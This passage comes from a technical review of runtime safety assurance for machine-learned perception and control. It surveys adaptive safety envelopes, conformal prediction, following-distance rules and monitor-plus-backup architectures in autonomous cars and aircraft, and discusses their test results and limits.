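Suppose a pedestrian can continue along the pavement, with a utility of 2, or step into the road, with a utility of 0. The probability of stepping out is 5 per cent if β is 1.5 and 45 per cent if β is 0.1. If the car initially gives both values equal weight, it estimates the probability at 25 per cent. If the pedestrian then takes one step towards the road, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the low β to 90 per cent, and the probability of another such step rises to 41 per cent. That weight then falls below one half only after five steps along the pavement. The forecast therefore widens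 quickly and narrows slowly, which is safer than the reverse.

A low β does not mean that the pedestrian is irrational. They may be avoiding a puddle that the model leaves out.

Earlier versions of this method calculated the probability of every possible position, so the robots had to move slowly and could account for at most two people. Lu and colleagues instead simulate many random futures in parallel on a graphics card. Their program produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent program on an ordinary processor.

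Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to cars. Their forecasts come from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how another driver will steer and accelerate and gives a variance for each prediction. They divide the variance by β, which ranges from 1 at full confidence down to 0.03, so the standard deviation can grow almost sixfold. Reachability analysis then finds every place the other car could reach within three seconds. Solving this for each β while driving would take too long, so they trained a network in advance to approximate the answer for all of them, and each check takes about 4 milliseconds.

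They tested the method on two scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, with the autonomous car approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. In one scene, another driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With a fixed confidence, the car detected the danger 10 metres before the stop line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. With the adaptive forecast, it detected the danger at 52 metres and stopped with moderate braking of 4.2 m/s². In the other scene, another driver runs a stop sign. The car detected the danger at 6 metres with the fixed confidence and at 48 metres with the adaptive forecast, and avoided a crash only with the adaptive forecast.

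Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because the network was likely to predict them badly, and they tuned the lower limit of β by hand until the car was safe in both. The tests show that a wider forecast can give a car about two seconds of extra warning, but not how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary drive.

### Regions based on past errors

Conformal prediction can set the size of the forecast from recorded errors instead of a hand-tuned limit. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, calculate how far a network's forecasts were from pedestrians' true positions in recorded cases. For each future step, the car must then satisfy

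distance from the predicted position ≥ safety distance + C

where C is the error bound that split conformal prediction gives for that step with a miss rate of δ/T. Dividing the failure probability δ by the number of steps T keeps the total risk over the whole drive below δ.

Dividing δ by T requires a lot of data. In a test in the CARLA driving simulator, a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. With 1,500 calibration recordings, δ = 0.05 and T = 30, C is the second-largest error in the set.

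In simulation, the car kept its safety distance in 99 of 100 test runs, while the theory allows an average of five failures. However, the proof does not strictly cover these runs, because the drive lasted 60 steps instead of 30, the researchers used the smallest of the C values calculated at different times, and they let the planner relax the safety condition when no plan satisfied it.

The proof also assumes that pedestrians do not react to the car. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, drop this assumption by using adaptive conformal inference (ACI). Their regions grow and shrink with the errors observed during the drive. The error of a forecast three steps ahead is known only three steps later, so each update relies on older forecasts. The guarantee covers only the average over many one-step forecasts and holds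 only if the planner always finds a solution.

That condition often failed in their own test, in which a simulated drone dodged a flying frisbee. With a target failure rate of 2.5 per cent, the planner had a solution in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs, compared with 97 per cent for a standard method that assumes Gaussian errors. When it had a solution, it nearly always avoided the frisbee, and passed it at a little over half the standard method's distance. Dixit and colleagues blame sudden changes in the size of the regions and suggest adding a backup controller, which a car on a busy road would also need.

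### Adjusting caution directly

A region around every pedestrian can also make a car respond to errors that do not matter. If the forecast is wrong about someone on the far side of a square, ACI enlarges the regions around everyone. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the regions and adjust the robot's caution instead. The robot's planner weighs progress towards its goal against distance from people, and a number λ sets the weight on distance. In their navigation test, the rule amounts to

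λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(2 − d_t)

where d_t is the distance to the nearest person in metres and η is a step size. Whenever someone comes closer than two metres, λ rises and the robot keeps further away. A forecasting error has no effect on λ unless it brings the robot close to somebody.

The guarantee resembles that of ACI. The distance averaged over time can fall below two metres only by an amount that shrinks as driving continues, provided that some value of λ makes the driving cautious enough to restore the distance within a fixed number of steps.

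Lekeufack and colleagues tested this on one video of a crowded university campus. The simulated robot had to cross the scene while the people moved exactly as they had in the recording.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on distance | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Regions set by ACI | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Adjusted caution, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
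| Adjusted caution, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | No |
| Fixed high caution | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

With a large enough η, the robot was faster than with ACI and did not collide. At η = 50, it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target, but still hit someone. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the robot collides. For a car, the smallest distance from pedestrians matters much more than the average.

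The ACI planner sometimes collided with people because its regions grew so large that the robot stood still and people walked into it. Real pedestrians would probably have walked around a stationary robot, so the recording may make ACI look worse than it is.

### Tests on recorded traffic

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) tested conformal margins on recordings of real traffic. They used 300 drives from the public nuPlan dataset, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For one moment in each drive, a planner proposed 15 paths for the next four seconds and selected one. Chang and Ahmed compared the clearance predicted for that path with the clearance it would have had from the recorded road users.

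They calibrated the error of the selected path rather than the errors of all 15 paths. A planner that prefers paths with high predicted clearance tends to select those whose clearance it has overestimated, so the average error over all the paths could be smaller than the error of the selected path.

They used half the drives for calibration and half for testing, and compared two ways of predicting clearance. One uses a single forecast of how other road users will move. The other samples many possible futures and averages the smallest 10 per cent of the resulting clearances. Calibration then subtracts a correction, shown in the table, from the predicted clearance. A path is certified if the result is at least zero.

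| Prediction | Target coverage | Correction | Actual coverage | Paths certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst 10 per cent | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst 10 per cent | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

Both predictions met their targets, as expected in theory when test and calibration drives come from the same mix, but the cautious prediction is more useful. The single forecast is sometimes badly wrong, so calibration has to subtract a large amount from every path, even on quiet roads. The cautious prediction is already low in difficult cases and needs almost no further correction. A good uncertainty signal therefore makes the envelope larger at the same level of coverage.

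With a 90 per cent target, the cautious method still certified a path that overlapped another road user in three of the 150 test drives (2 per cent), within the 10 per cent that the guarantee permits. In reality, the other drivers might have braked or swerved, but a car could hardly rely on this margin alone.

Calibrating each city separately gave the single forecast corrections of 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. The Singapore figure results from a few large errors among only 50 calibration drives, so it reflects the small sample more than the city's traffic. The corrections for the cautious prediction were between 0.02 and 0.24 metres.

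Chang and Ahmed also let a simplified, uncalibrated version of the rule change the planner's choices in 50 simulated scenarios. This version kept the planner's original path 93 per cent of the time, and the average smallest clearance rose only from 1.22 to 1.24 metres. They do not treat this as evidence of improved safety, and they claim no guarantee for a car that keeps replanning as it drives.

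Other recent work studies traffic that differs from the calibration data. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also uses nuPlan, and reports the size and coverage of its regions separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates synthetic data to imitate the new conditions and enlarges its regions to allow for the remaining difference, but it was tested in a simulator. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a network to choose the safety margin during operation. Its robot fell just short of the promised 99 per cent safety rate because the network chose margins imperfectly.

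### Following distance

On a motorway, most of a car's safety depends on its gap to the vehicle ahead. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules calculate the smallest safe gap as

d = v_r τ + ½aτ² + (v_r + aτ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and τ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_f. If the formula gives a negative value, the required gap is zero.

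With both cars at 25 m/s, τ at 0.5 seconds, a at 0.3 g, b_r at 0.6 g and b_f at 1 g, the formula gives the 40.5 metres that Koopman and colleagues calculated for a dry road.

RSS assumes the speeds and the gap are known, but a car has to estimate them with learned perception. *PURSS* (perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), proposes an extension to handle this uncertainty. Perception supplies a set of plausible scenes instead of a single one, and the car may take only actions that RSS would permit in all of them.

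Suppose perception may misjudge the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s and the gap by up to 3 metres. If the front car is travelling at 23 m/s instead of the estimated 25, it stops in 4.9 metres less. The measured gap must therefore be at least 40.5 + 4.9 + 3 = 48.4 metres. The extra 7.9 metres protect against errors of this size and equal only about a third of a second of driving at 25 m/s.

Errors about whether an object exists are harder to include in the set of plausible scenes. If the set contains an undetected car just ahead, no speed is safe. The designer therefore has to decide when a region counts as empty. The detection range d in the stopping formula is the farthest distance at which perception can establish this. PURSS can use well-calibrated estimates of perception error to widen the gap, but it cannot calibrate them.

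RSS also doesn't account for what a driver could infer from the situation. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) consider such physics-based rules insufficient for human-like risk assessment because they leave out knowledge about how road users interact. For example, a ball rolling into the street changes neither v_f nor b_f, but most drivers would slow down because a child might follow it.

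### Restricting where and when the car may drive

If a car has lost its side radar, a larger gap does not help much. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed that a car keep a description of its operational design domain (ODD) on board and narrow that domain when its capabilities decline. For instance, a car without side radar might continue in its lane but no longer change lanes, and one with a weakened front sensor might keep to slower roads. The car then does not have to make an emergency stop for every fault.

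Schneider and colleagues generalise this into "dynamic risk management", in which the system repeatedly assesses both the risk in its surroundings and its own current capabilities, then plans the best performance that is still safe. They aim to replace worst-case assumptions made during design with information available on the road. They present the approach as a vision with some finished building blocks, and list how to choose the boundary between safe and unsafe situations among the unsolved problems.

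#### Estimating the rate of accidents

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, calculate such a risk from a diagram that engineers draw up during design. The diagram shows threats, such as an obstacle in the road, and the barriers that keep each threat from becoming a crash, such as the learned controller and automatic emergency braking. The expected rate of crashes is

crash rate = threat rate × product of the barriers' failure probabilities

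The failure probabilities change during the drive. In the example, the learned controller becomes less reliable as the score of an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rises. Emergency braking becomes less reliable in rain and stops working if the radar fails.

Suppose an obstacle appears every ten minutes. If the controller fails to avoid it 5 per cent of the time and emergency braking fails 10 per cent of the time, the formula predicts a crash every 2,000 minutes. If heavy rain raises these failure rates to 30 and 40 per cent, the formula predicts a crash every 83 minutes. A car could slow down or stop in response to such an increase in predicted crash frequency.

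The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, given the weather and the known faults. But spray on the road might blind the camera and weaken the radar at the same time. If emergency braking always failed when the controller did, the crash in heavy rain would come after 33 minutes.

Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated risk and collisions in 600 simulated drives, and the calculation added only 0.3 milliseconds to the monitors' running time. The correlation shows that riskier drives received higher estimates, but a designer would also need to know whether the predicted rates were right before setting a limit in crashes per hour, and correlation does not show this.

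#### Linking confidence to measured conditions

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, tie confidence in a network to measurable conditions. Their example is an automated valet-parking system whose object detector must not miss pedestrians. They trace the causes of a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, back to conditions like fog, poor lighting or a wet surface. They then divide each condition into numerical classes. Fog has five, ranging from visibility of at least 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres, and heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour.

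A Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the training data and the detector. During operation, the system enters the measured conditions into the network to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and the variance of that estimate. The network also gives engineers and regulators a reason they can examine, such as fog, which an OOD score alone does not provide.

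Broad classes of conditions can make speed limits much stricter than necessary. The second-worst fog class covers visibility from 60 to 244 metres. If a car could detect obstacles exactly as far away as the visibility distance, the stopping formula with the earlier values would permit 72 km/h at 60 metres and 152 km/h at 244 metres, so a single limit for the whole class would have to be 72 km/h.

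Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore also use decision trees to learn finer boundaries from simulated drives. The learned rules can contradict each other, so people need to check them. In the paper's printed example, one rule places speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same lighting, fog and sun conditions if there is not too much rain. A car driving at 60 km/h in those conditions would be outside the ODD under the first rule and inside it under the second.

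### What regulations require and companies disclose

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without constant supervision by the driver. It ties speed to how far ahead the system can detect other vehicles. The manufacturer must declare this range, which must be at least 46 metres for a system with a top speed of 60 km/h. This is consistent with the stopping formula, which gives a maximum of 62 km/h for that range, assuming braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second.

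The regulation also requires strategies for detecting and compensating for conditions that shorten the range. The system may block activation, return control to the driver or reduce the car's speed. The regulation does not specify how much slower the car must go. If fog halved the range to 23 metres, the same formula would permit 42 km/h, but a manufacturer could choose another rule and justify it to the approval authority.

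A wider UN regulation, largely drafted by early 2026, covers automated driving systems in general. It relies less on fixed numbers and more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer submits for assessment. This suits adaptive envelopes, because no single range or speed describes them. The outcome then also depends heavily on how closely assessors examine the calibration of the uncertainty signal.

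Companies disclose some of their systems' operating limits. Mercedes-Benz has told customers that its Drive Pilot system, which the German authorities approved under Regulation 157, does not operate in heavy rain, and that a sensor in the wheel well detects water on the road. Waymo has described using its driverless taxis as mobile weather stations to measure fog. It also paused its service in the San Francisco area during a flash-flood warning in December 2025.

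Such announcements let passengers know when a service may be unavailable, but omit the visibility at which a car begins to slow down, how much it slows, and how often its estimate of visibility is wrong. Without these figures, outsiders learn about the limits mainly from failures, such as the crashes in poor visibility that led US regulators to investigate Tesla, or the Waymo cars that stopped in traffic during a San Francisco power cut.

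## Avionics: runtime assurance for learned functions in aircraft

Aircraft makers have to justify their software in more detail than car makers do. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They do this by tracing the code to requirements and testing until all of it has run. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a neural network's source code can be traced to a requirement. The network also runs the same code for every image, so a short test can run all of it without showing how the network responds to an unfamiliar runway.

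Aviation engineers therefore often leave the network unverified and surround it with a verified monitor and a verified backup. They call this runtime assurance, and *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Simplex. It also appeals to manufacturers, who may be able to update the network later with less recertification.

The approach helps only if the monitor and the backup are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer lists this requirement as a potential problem. A backup that stops an aircraft on a taxiway can be simple, but one that lands it in fog without the camera network may be as complex as that network.

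### What ASTM F3269 requires

The reference design comes from ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard mainly concerns drones but may also suit crewed aircraft. In the design, four verified parts surround an unverified "complex function", such as a neural network.

| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check incoming data for valid ranges and consistency, and state their accuracy and delay |
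| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select one source of commands |
| Switch | Follow only the monitor's selection, and pass on commands from exactly one source at all times |
| Recovery function | Use only verified data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its limits |

The input manager matters because a correct monitor can still do harm if it receives bad data. For example, false sensor readings led the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72 to push the plane's nose down in 2008. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the four parts need the same level of assurance the complex function would have needed. If a failure of the network could be catastrophic, the monitor and the backup have to meet aviation's strictest assurance level.

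The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 10 m/s, the monitor and the switch take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the drone can brake at 4 m/s². It covers 3 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so the threshold must be at least 15.5 metres inside the boundary. At 5 m/s the drone would need only about 4.6 metres, but a fixed threshold has to allow for the highest speed even when the drone is flying slowly.

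The ASTM standard permits both fixed and changing thresholds, as long as the designer determines them during design. An adaptive envelope can meet this condition if its formula is fixed in advance and only its inputs change in flight. According to the standard, changing thresholds need constant recalculation, may be imprecise, and may require an extra margin.

A harder condition for adaptive envelopes to meet is that the monitor may use only verified data. Disagreement among five networks is the output of unverified software. The input manager can check that the disagreement value is in range and arrives on time, but these checks do not show that low disagreement means a small error.

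The designer must also calculate where the protection works. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the conditions in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the covered conditions are

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

For example, if the monitors need 1 kilometre of visibility and the brakes cannot hold the aircraft on ice, the aircraft may use the network only on ice-free runways with at least 1 kilometre of visibility. The formula alone could count a condition as covered even if the only monitor there detects a boundary violation and the only recovery function there corrects a stall. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore also require that every point have a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function.

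Keeping the aircraft within its limits is mandatory, while an acceptable false-alarm rate is only recommended, and the designer chooses that rate.

### Steering along a runway by camera

Taxiing is the best-documented test case, and it is convenient because an aircraft on the ground can stop. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a network uses the images to estimate the aircraft's angle to the runway and its cross-track error, which is the distance between the nose wheel and the centreline. An ordinary controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft towards the centreline.

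Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error by conventional means. The preferred monitor integrates the velocity measured by GPS. A second monitor, which finds the painted line with classical edge detection, corrects the GPS position and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. If neither is available, an inertial monitor integrates the aircraft's measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate.

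This order makes sense because the errors grow at different rates. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 metres in the same time, because the monitor integrates acceleration twice to get position.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest current confidence. A contingency manager then uses the aircraft's position and predicted stopping point to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Suppose the aircraft points 3 degrees away from the centreline and brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 1 second. At 12 m/s, it needs 48 metres to stop and drifts another 2.5 metres sideways, while at 6 m/s it needs 15 metres and drifts another 0.8 metres. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which avoids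 some unnecessary stops on the runway.

Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. It helps the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command. A wrong reading could therefore return control to the network too early, but the position monitors would still be working.

The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy project's website. The team deliberately trained networks poorly. One trained only on morning images steered the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images steered it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe.

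Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or any error figures, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail. The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Those proofs cover the switching logic, but not whether the GPS signal is accurate or the painted line is visible.

### The probability of being close to the centreline

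In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculate an assurance measure, which is the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. Its inputs are the network's estimates of offset and angle, the camera image, and an alarm for out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probabilities of a hidden quantity as observations arrive. The hidden quantity is the true offset, divided into nine intervals. A set of 280 decision trees turns each image into a probability for each interval, and the network combines these probabilities with the earlier offset and the expected effect of the steering. It also forecasts the offset up to about two seconds ahead, in steps of 0.33 seconds. The team based this horizon on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing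 the 2-metre limit.

The aircraft no longer counts as assured when the probability of being more than 2 metres from the runway centreline reaches 30 per cent. Software then decides whether to continue, slow down or stop. The team and its industrial partners chose 30 per cent to avoid both runway overruns and too many stops. If the only choice were between stopping and continuing, this threshold would imply that a missed violation is 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop (70 divided by 30). An aircraft 2 metres from the centreline is normally still well inside the runway, which may explain a ratio that seems low for an accident.

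The tests used a flight simulator, with times of day and weather not used in developing either the network or the model. In the table, "network alone" means an alarm goes off when the network's own estimate exceeds 2 metres. A false alarm is one that goes off while the aircraft is within the limit. The percentages follow from the published detection rates.

| Training images | Test | Violations detected, network alone | Violations detected, measure | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, measure |
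|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

In the overcast test at 12:15, the network almost never indicated that the aircraft was too far from the line. The measure detected nearly every violation, but it also raised false alarms in a fifth of the safe cases. At 11:45, the measure missed one violation in five.

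The threshold has a weakness that these tests do not show. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model so that its probabilities become uniform when the observations are unlike its own data. Seven of the nine intervals lie within 2 metres of the line, so if all nine are equally likely, the chance of a violation is two in nine, or 22 per cent, which is below the threshold. The aircraft could continue even though the model had no useful information about the aircraft's position. A designer could fix this by weighting the intervals by their width or by treating a uniform result as an alarm.

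The measure also depends on decision trees trained on about 37,000 images, so it contains a learned component itself. Asaadi and colleagues argue that the model is simple enough to inspect and verify formally, but leave most of that work for later. Their earlier method, in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), modeled the network's error with a Gaussian process. This needed too much computation for images, so they replaced it with the trees.

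### How safe operation can hide a growing risk

A good safety record creates pressure to relax the limits. An airport might, for instance, let aircraft stray further from the centreline in clear weather to clear the runway sooner. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) warn of "practical drift", in which many small, reasonable relaxations use up the safety margin while nothing goes wrong. They see this danger in schemes that trade safety against performance during operation, and many adaptive envelopes are schemes of this kind.

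Suppose the target is at most one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations, as in their example, but the true rate after some relaxation is ten per million. There would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no overruns in 100,000 operations, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the relaxation was safe.

The proposed remedy is to track failures of individual safeguards as well as accidents. For example, engineers can count how often the system fails to disconnect a faulty perception network. These failures should be far more common than overruns. Engineers then use the counts to update the estimated risk and compare it with the level the regulator approved. An adaptive envelope remains possible, but somebody has to check periodically whether the wider limits are still justified.

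### Switching between two networks

The other taxiing systems respond to a poor estimate by slowing or stopping. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) adds the option of switching to another network. The design combines two NASA tools, SYSAI, which identifies where each network works before deployment, and R2U2, which checks the resulting rules on board.

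One simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of 20 values for each of two variables would take 20 hours, and with four variables it would take 333 days. To avoid this, SYSAI fits a statistical model to the completed runs and places new ones near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It then describes the safe region with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that the monitor can check quickly.

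The network was trained on images taken at 9:00, and its success rate dropped after 14:00, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. The monitor therefore allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

Another test simulated dirt on the lens by blacking out part of the image. Network 1 was more accurate overall but failed when the dirt covered certain areas, while network 2 was much less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches from network 1 to network 2 when it detects dirt in one of those areas, and to a verified fallback when neither network meets the requirements.

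R2U2 reads its signals about once a second and can check conditions over time. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft is already far to the right and keeps pointing right for more than 10 seconds. He and Schumann tolerate short violations because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms, but this requires room for the aircraft to drift before the alarm. At 5 m/s and an angle of 3 degrees, it drifts 2.6 metres in 10 seconds.

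Some of the rules also rely on the offset estimated by the network they are supposed to check. If the network's estimate places the aircraft on the centreline when it is far to the right, the rule for the right-hand edge will not raise an alarm. The navigation system provides a partly independent check, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified. They give detailed results for the two networks but not for how often the complete monitor would prevent the aircraft from leaving the runway.

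### Checking a landing with spare measurements

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that outputs an image position and an expected error for each feature it detects. The training loss assumes a Gaussian distribution and rewards calibrated error estimates.

The system then applies a check adapted from GPS receivers, which can test whether satellite signals agree when they receive more than they need. Suppose a network finds the four corners of a runway. Each corner has two image coordinates, which gives eight measurements. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over to test consistency. The limit on the scaled sum of squared residuals is 5.99 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, as in the residual test described earlier, and 23.0 for one false alarm in 100,000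 cases.

The tolerance therefore changes with every image. A residual of 6 pixels adds 9 to the sum if the network predicts an uncertainty of 2 pixels, but only 1 if it predicts 6. A network that underestimates its uncertainty will cause false alarms, and one that overestimates it can hide a real error. The check also cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other, such as when the network finds all four corners of the wrong runway.

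### Learning when to open the parachute

An aircraft can resume taxiing after a false alarm, but the drone in the study by Lazarus and colleagues cannot resume flight once its parachute is open. The obvious rule, opening the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the permitted airspace, does not distinguish a drone flying along the edge from one heading straight for it.

Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a better rule. They kept it simple enough to verify by using a weighted sum of a few quantities, although the simulator tracks more than 250 variables. The quantities are the distance to the edge and the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute is already open. The rule is to calculate one sum for continuing and another for opening the parachute, then take the action with the higher sum.

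Training was difficult because the algorithm learns by trying random actions, and opening the parachute ends the flight. If the parachute had a 0.5 per cent chance of opening at each step, fewer than 1 per cent of flights would last 1,000 steps, so the algorithm would hardly ever have a completed mission to learn from. The team solved this by first training it on flights controlled by the fixed-distance rule.

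They then tested both rules in random winds strong enough to push an unprotected drone out of its airspace in about a quarter of flights. The learned rule gave a better trade-off between leaving the airspace and opening the parachute across the settings they tried. These results come from one simple route in a simulator. The trigger point adapts only to the drone's motion and the wind, so it would be the same for a reliable autopilot and an unreliable one in the same situation.

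### Estimating the flight envelope itself

The methods so far take the aircraft's outer limits as given. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2019) estimates these limits for a tailless fighter design with 13 control effectors. The paper defines the envelope as all states that the aircraft can reach from steady flight within 1.5 seconds and from which it can return to steady flight within another 1.5 seconds.

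The usual reachability calculation is not feasible here because the envelope has seven dimensions: altitude, speed, two airflow angles and three rotation rates. Yin and colleagues instead simulate 10,000 short flights with extreme control inputs. Some run forwards from steady flight, and others run backwards in time to find states from which recovery is possible. If f(x) is the density of forward flights at state x, and b(x) the density of backward flights, the safety score is

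f(x)b(x) / (highest value of this product)

A score near 1 means that many of the simulated flights lead to the state and back, and a score near 0 means that hardly any do. The score depends on how the method samples the control inputs, so it is not the probability of avoiding a crash.

The aircraft cannot run these simulations in flight, so it carries the results in a table. The published ranges and step sizes imply about 8.6 million grid points. The controller can use the table either to cut off any command beyond a chosen score or to reduce commands gradually throughout the flight as the score falls.

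In a simulation, the pilot's commanded angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the airflow) rose to 90 degrees and fell back within four seconds. Without protection the aircraft went out of control, but both forms of protection prevented this. The hard limit cut off the top of the command, while the gradual version scaled the whole command down. In another manoeuvre, which combined angle of attack with sideslip, the gradual version also reduced the angle of attack so that the aircraft could safely sideslip more, which the separate hard limits could not do. Two manoeuvres are too few to show which version is safer.

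### Tests in the air

The best-known flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023, controllers trained with machine learning flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time but did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft can also disconnect an experimental controller automatically when it exceeds preset limits. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which would hardly be possible if every change needed conventional certification first.

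The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of drone collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in large tables. A neural network can approximate such a table with about a thousandth of the memory, but engineers then have to guard against approximation errors. Cofer's 2020 plan combined a learned avoidance function with a conventional one, a runtime monitor and a contingency manager. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision avoidance network with runtime assurance.

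Ancel and colleagues (2024) describe NASA flight tests of small drones intended for cities. The safety software runs independently of the unverified autopilot and assesses risk during flight. It can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or leave this to the pilot.

Shield AI (2025), which makes software for uncrewed military aircraft, announced that it was developing a system with several monitors to comply with ASTM F3269-21. Monitors can disagree, for example when one detects terrain below and another detects traffic above, so the standard requires a component that selects a single response.

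### Which aircraft limits adapt

The table separates two questions: whether a system uses uncertainty about its learned component, and whether its response is gradual.

| System | Uses uncertainty about the learned component | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Cofer | Only for returning to normal operation | Three commands: normal, slow, halt |
| Taxiing, Asaadi and colleagues | Yes, recalculated continuously | Three commands, with a fixed 30 per cent threshold |
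| Taxiing, He and Schumann | Indirectly, through conditions such as light and dirt | Switch at thresholds set before deployment |
| Landing, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* | Yes, for each feature in the image | Integrity check on the position estimate |
| Parachute, Lazarus and colleagues | No | One-way switch that depends on speed and wind |
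| Flight envelope, Yin and colleagues | No | Hard limit or gradual reduction of commands |

None of these systems continuously tightens an aircraft's limits as its learned component becomes less reliable and relaxes them as it becomes more reliable. The taxiing measure comes closest to supplying the reliability signal, and the fighter's envelope protection comes closest to adjusting the limits in response. In aviation, researchers have mostly tested the parts of such a system separately and in simulation.

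One practical reason is that engineers can test every transition between three commands, while a continuously moving limit has far more possible behaviours to verify. Three speed levels may also be enough on a runway. In flight, where an aeroplane cannot stop, a gradual response would be more valuable but also harder to certify.

### Regulation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work in a team with people. He and Schumann list the objectives that apply to a system like theirs. For example, the applicant must record the conditions that the training data cover and provide quantified guarantees of how well the network generalises. The applicant then decides whether this evidence is enough or the system needs additional risk mitigation, such as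 a runtime monitor.

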